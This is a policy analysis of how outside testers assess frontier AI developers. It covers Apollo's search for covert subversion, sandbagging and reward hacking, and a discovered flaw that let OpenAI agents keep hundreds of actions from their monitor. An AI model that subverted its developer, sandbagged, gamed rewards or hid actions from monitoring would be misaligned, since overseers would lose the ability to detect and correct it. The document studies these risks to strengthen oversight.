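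Other testers have closer financial ties. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The credit rating comparison supports their concern, but nobody has shown that the relationship has affected Accenture's findings.

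Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, testers could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has proposed that governments license testers, so he has a stake in the argument. The Gujarat case suggests that licensing alone would not be enough, since the regulator there had already certified the auditors who filed false reports.

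Staff also move between testers and developers. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had come from outside testers, Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak from AISI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and a former employee may know where a developer's tests are weak. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger.

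Researchers who test a model without an invitation avoid many of these pressures because no developer appointed them. But they may lose their accounts or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Though they are freer to criticise a developer than appointed testers are, they tend to have less access and less protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

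Outside testers also depend on the developer's employees to explain the data and answer questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company was investigating a leak about the internal design of its models. It suspected the three had passed information to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it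 hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers it fired had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside testing group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

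The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and that the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

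Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for her work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, but the newspaper didn't report what the company thought she did wrong. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies that he leaked confidential information to reporters.

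Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and an employee can both raise good safety concerns and mishandle secrets.

The dismissals could make outside testing harder even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. That claim comes from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect. But employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. Outside investigators need employees to volunteer facts that an outsider may not know to ask about, such as that a set of transcripts is incomplete. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors, which would help whichever account is true.

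One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, has not come true so far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Taking part in a test and controlling it

A tester invited to work inside a developer's offices isn't necessarily independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for distinguishing participation from control. They separate design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over computing, data, funding and access to models. They also ask on what terms a tester gets these resources, whether those resources are good enough for the job, and whether the tester can publish and repeat the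 work without anyone's approval.

They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In a test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and contributed to the analysis. Kenyan staff co-authored the report. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, the tasks ran on a lead institute's platform, and there is no record of Kenya's institute running a model itself.

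Kenya therefore had some influence over the content of the test, but might not have been able to repeat it alone. The automated graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the grading errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't own the scoring system.

National wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues point out that public records can't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role or had no alternative.

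In the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the resources they needed reached partial independence at most. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Two projects reached high independence. One, a South African study of how well models recognise sentiment in African languages, used the university's own hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Independent testing can therefore be cheap if the question doesn't require access that only a developer can grant.

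The investigation at OpenAI described earlier is a harder case because, in the framework's terms, its three investigators had much more control over the analysis than over the evidence. They had considerable design authority, since they chose most of their questions within the agreed scope and reached their own conclusions. But OpenAI controlled the transcripts, the computing and the length of the visits, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

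### When there is no right answer to check

The results from Gujarat apply best to AI tests that another team can repeat. A pollution reading has a right answer, or close to one, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. Similarly, if an AI tester reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises, another team could run the same checkpoint on a random sample of the exercises and compare the results. Some measurements still depend heavily on judgement, as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

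Red-teaming has no equivalent of the second reading. If one team searches a model for two weeks and reports nothing serious, and another team then finds a dangerous failure, the first team may have been careless or afraid to offend the developer, or it may have searched competently in a different place. Nine competent usability teams agreed little about Hotmail, so a missed failure doesn't prove that a team did bad work.

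Paying for accuracy is also hard to transfer to AI testing. A payment for each failure would encourage testers to report many trivial ones, and a flat fee gives them no financial reason to search hard. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help: whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. AI testers could occasionally be given a model with a planted flaw, as in an auditing game, to record how often they find it. This would use some of their scarce time, and a team that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

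Pressure from a developer would probably also take a different form. Gujarat's auditors often invented numbers, and nothing comparable is known among the leading AI testers. A tester who wants another invitation can choose a safer question or soften a sentence without writing anything false, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal either. Gujarat's reports were also so poor at the start that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed they were unreliable. For both reasons, the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to how much independence would improve AI testing.

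## The terms outside testers are now offered

An outside tester's agreement with the developer mostly determines how freely the tester can search a model for failures and how much it may publish afterwards. Several documents now describe what these agreements should contain, but few of the documents are binding.

### What the written standards ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets the clearest norm for testing time. Developers that sign it promise to give testing teams enough time, access, information, staff and computing power. The code treats at least 20 business days as enough time for most testing methods.

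Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU law behind it, the AI Act, applies whether or not a company signs. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. A regulator could therefore ask a signatory why its testers got only three days, but the testers have no right to 20 days.

Twenty business days would be longer than most of the documented testing windows. A team of four would have 640 working hours, whereas AISI's team had used 240 when it ran out of time in the sandbagging game. Under AISI's three-tier scheme, a week or more would remain for expert red-teaming after the automated and manual tests. However, the norm doesn't specify staffing or computing power. Under the shared usage limit in the earlier example, five testers would need more than 40 business days to run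 AISI's hacking exercises at the full budget.

The code also lets a developer go without outside testers if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model already assessed under the code, or if the developer looked early for qualified outsiders and couldn't find any. More funding for testers would make the second situation rarer. The first exemption is a bigger weakness, because the developer makes the comparison and can get it wrong. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests but worse in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks.

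Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The first gives a tester black-box access and minimal information, the second grey-box access and substantial information, and the third white-box access and comprehensive information. The levels are labels for describing engagements, and no developer has to offer any of them. Access and information don't always go together. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face were never able to run the main model involved, but they learned a great deal once OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

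Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. They range from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checks that should be reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An audit can also go wrong without deception, for example if the developer's first set of records is incomplete, as OpenAI's was.

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testing organisations. It sets minimum conditions for their access, independence and transparency, and testers can use it to make their terms comparable. Transluce, for example, promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to record its working conditions against AEF-1, so that readers can see where they fall short.

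Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory annual audits of large AI developers. A yearly audit seems better suited to checking a company's procedures than to finding failures in a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by September METR was publishing its evaluation of Opus 5.5, so a yearly auditor could miss a whole generation of models. Mandatory audits can also be dishonest, as the yearly pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

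### Six embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and pledged to let outside testers work inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised outsiders "employee-like access" at his company. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

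The table shows the terms the two companies have offered since. The terms for METR at Anthropic come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Those for Accenture come from the same report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Transluce published its own terms, and thezvi quotes the terms for the other testers at OpenAI. "Not stated" means none of these accounts gives the term.

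| Tester | Staff | Length | Access | Who pays | Who approves staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (announced 15 October) | 6 | Not stated | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | METR | Not stated | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |
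| Accenture at Anthropic (announced 18 September) | Not stated | Not stated | "Comparable to an employee's" when announced; more limited than METR's in October | Anthropic | Not stated | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI (16 November) | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Not stated | Not stated | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
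| Transluce at OpenAI (16 November) | Not stated | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI (16 November) | Not stated | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no payment | Not stated | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
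| Goodfire at OpenAI (16 November) | Not stated | Not stated | Model internals, during training | Not stated | Not stated | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce says OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable, but a developer could also use them to keep out a critic. That would be harder if the developer published a list of the people it rejected, with reasons.

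Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, approves of the four testers and welcomes the work but concludes it doesn't meet the pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce, which is not, also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

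OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. The industry does lack an agreed standard, but OpenAI could have copied the detailed proposals METR had published in October or the much wider access Anthropic had already given METR. OpenAI's promise of deeper access will be easier to judge in early 2027, when it and Transluce intend to begin a more complete assessment, though they haven't settled the details.

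### Seeing a model before it is finished

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wants testing to start earlier because a model can do harm before release, and METR made a similar case in a January 2025 essay. Another reason to start earlier is that testers may not be able to tell from the finished model how it came to behave as it does.

When a model passes every test at the end of training, training may have removed a tendency to cheat, or it may have taught the model to cheat in ways the tests don't catch, as in the OpenAI research that METR cited in its work on o3. Outside testers have some chance of telling which happened if they can compare earlier checkpoints and see which behaviour earned rewards. They might never be able to tell from more runs of the finished model.

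Apollo's assessment at OpenAI follows this reasoning. It will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer, which Apollo calls subversion:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

With only a final checkpoint, Apollo could test the second claim and part of the fourth. The first and third need records that only OpenAI has. Apollo will also see behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring and records of changes the company made during training. This puts Apollo in a much better position than it was in with Claude Opus 4.6, on which it gave no verdict.

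However, OpenAI selects the models, checkpoints and data. According to Mother Jones, it can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or creates security risks, or to protect intellectual property. If enough of the records are missing, the third claim could be impossible to support, because one serious attempt in the missing part would refute it. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should learn of any such gap Apollo knows about.

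METR's terms at OpenAI give it more freedom within a narrower area. For its first assessment, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. If it notices something odd in a transcript, it can investigate without first negotiating a new scope.

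METR cannot investigate a failure in any other run, including one caused by a training method that OpenAI used only in that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. Mother Jones reports that the proposal called for access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. METR could in principle use the training code to change one part of the training and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Without that test, it may be able to describe a failure in detail but not know its cause.

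Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A small team is well suited to this, because someone new to a set of tests can notice that it omits a whole kind of failure, as OpenAI's release tests omitted flattery. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the available models to check whether a gap matters.

Transluce has six weeks, which is longer than the EU code's 20 business days. But an assessment that begins in early December runs through Christmas and New Year, so the difference in working time may be smaller. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree to modest requests.

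Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will instead monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well find failures that OpenAI's staff would have missed, and OpenAI may fix them faster because the two work closely together. But if OpenAI directs the work, Goodfire is acting as part of OpenAI's red team, and readers have little basis for treating its findings as an independent check.

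### Talking to employees

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation.

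Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company's announcement includes discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources offered.

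The list probably matters most for failures that an outsider doesn't know to ask about. A tester who suspects a gap in a monitoring system can ask to speak with the engineer who built the system. But an employee who has noticed something strange in a different project may not be on the list, and may not want OpenAI to know that they raised it. Internal messages could reveal some of these problems, because people discuss them there long before they write a formal report.

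One advantage of an approved list, after the dismissals, is that the employees on it know they have permission to talk. A rule letting any employee talk privately to an assessor would be just as clear, and assessors would learn more. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to CNA.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings. But if an employee describes a failure that left no written trace, Apollo can look for it but may never be able to report it.

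### What testers may publish, and what they have published

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside testers could publish. According to a person familiar with the matter, Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. It now plans three tiers of access. Testers in the first tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which only METR has, adds employee-like access.

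SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. Until then, Anthropic could in principle prevent SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review.

The most substantial results so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. The assessment began before the embedded programme and is formally separate from it, but METR had similarly deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the only account found with staffing figures, reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. It also says that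 METR held about 15 interviews with employees and took no payment beyond free use of models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was far from certain and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. One measurement gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. More staff could have checked more of these alternatives, but some uncertainty would have remained, because the evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

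The access also led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's published risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public version could have criticised its reasoning but could not have compared it with internal data.

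Readers can check much less of this than METR could, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR had described. That is a serious argument here because the study was about what makes AI research faster, but it would be weaker for a study of whether a model lies to its users.

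METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't see the withheld evidence, but they can tell from the table that METR's investigation covered more than its public argument shows.

Earlier in the year, METR had accepted weaker terms at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system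 in pilot review*.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two organisations could not reveal on their own authority whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. These terms let outsiders find serious failures and help fix them, but gave the public very little information for judging the monitoring system.

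Transluce's agreement is better in one respect, since it lets Transluce say publicly whether OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of them was prone to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, it couldn't warn the public. It would report the finding to OpenAI and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. OpenAI could still fix the problem, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to make sure it did.

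None of OpenAI's four new assessors seems to have published results yet.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers worry that sensitive material will be stolen from outside testers. Two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August give this worry some support, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either.

In March, an attacker stole a key that METR used to run public models. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal server. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests produce such heavy traffic. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the unusual use, and it couldn't set a spending limit.

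In May, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly to reach frontier models. METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results, and some output from sensitive models had ended up there, also by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

These incidents happened at an organisation that takes security seriously. In February, METR (2026) had described controls that included approved devices, a list of permitted programs and strong login checks, but these didn't prevent a researcher from using a personal server. METR has since hired a security lead, widened its monitoring and brought in more outside help. Smaller testers may not be able to afford these measures, so funding would remove much of this obstacle.

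The incidents are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own equipment, but a weaker reason to withhold it from outsiders altogether. In the July pilot, both researchers used devices that OpenAI supplied and that never left its premises, so a break-in at METR's own systems wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's code. However, this arrangement makes testers depend on the developer's equipment, and they may have trouble bringing their own tools.

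Trade secrets are harder to protect because no device can stop people from remembering what they have read. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture because the same testers may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it tries to share this information, after an internal review, when the risk in question justifies it. METR's embedded team works behind an information barrier, so even METR staff on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's material.

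Withholding a model's architecture probably does little to hinder testers looking for flattery, cheating or a weak filter, because these show up in the model's behaviour. It could hinder them more when they are checking whether monitors can still follow the model's reasoning, since a new design might move some of that reasoning out of the text. The information testers most need here may also be what a rival would most like to have. Better security can't resolve that conflict, but a trusted body with no commercial interest, such as a government institute, could read the full evidence and say whether it supports the testers' public conclusions.

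### What more money would change

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's team at Anthropic is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares embedded testers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

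Krell gives no data, but his point about coverage is plausible. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 and addressed only a few questions about one kind of risk. A team of six could cover several such questions in a year, but not everything a frontier developer does.

Small teams can still find important failures quickly when they have deep access to one system. The July pilot at OpenAI took about six person-weeks. In March 2026, METR reported that a single staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise shows how many vulnerabilities remained, but both suggest that the developers' own staff had missed enough for a newcomer to find some within weeks.

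More money would let testers examine more systems in this way and return to check the fixes, if the developer agreed. The money would take time to help, because METR says it is short of talent rather than funds. Computing is less of a problem in embedded work than in ordinary outside testing, since OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. But this help makes testers less independent, because a developer that supplies the computing can also limit it. Outside funding would remove this dependence for tests that can run elsewhere, but not for tests of a model that never leaves the developer's systems.

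METR would need OpenAI's consent to examine a second training run there, and Transluce would need the developer's consent to publish what it learns about an internal-only model. A larger budget would not remove either limit. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years, compared with METR's $71 million in pledges. Yet in mid-October, METR had employee-like access and could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, while Accenture had more limited access and publication rights.
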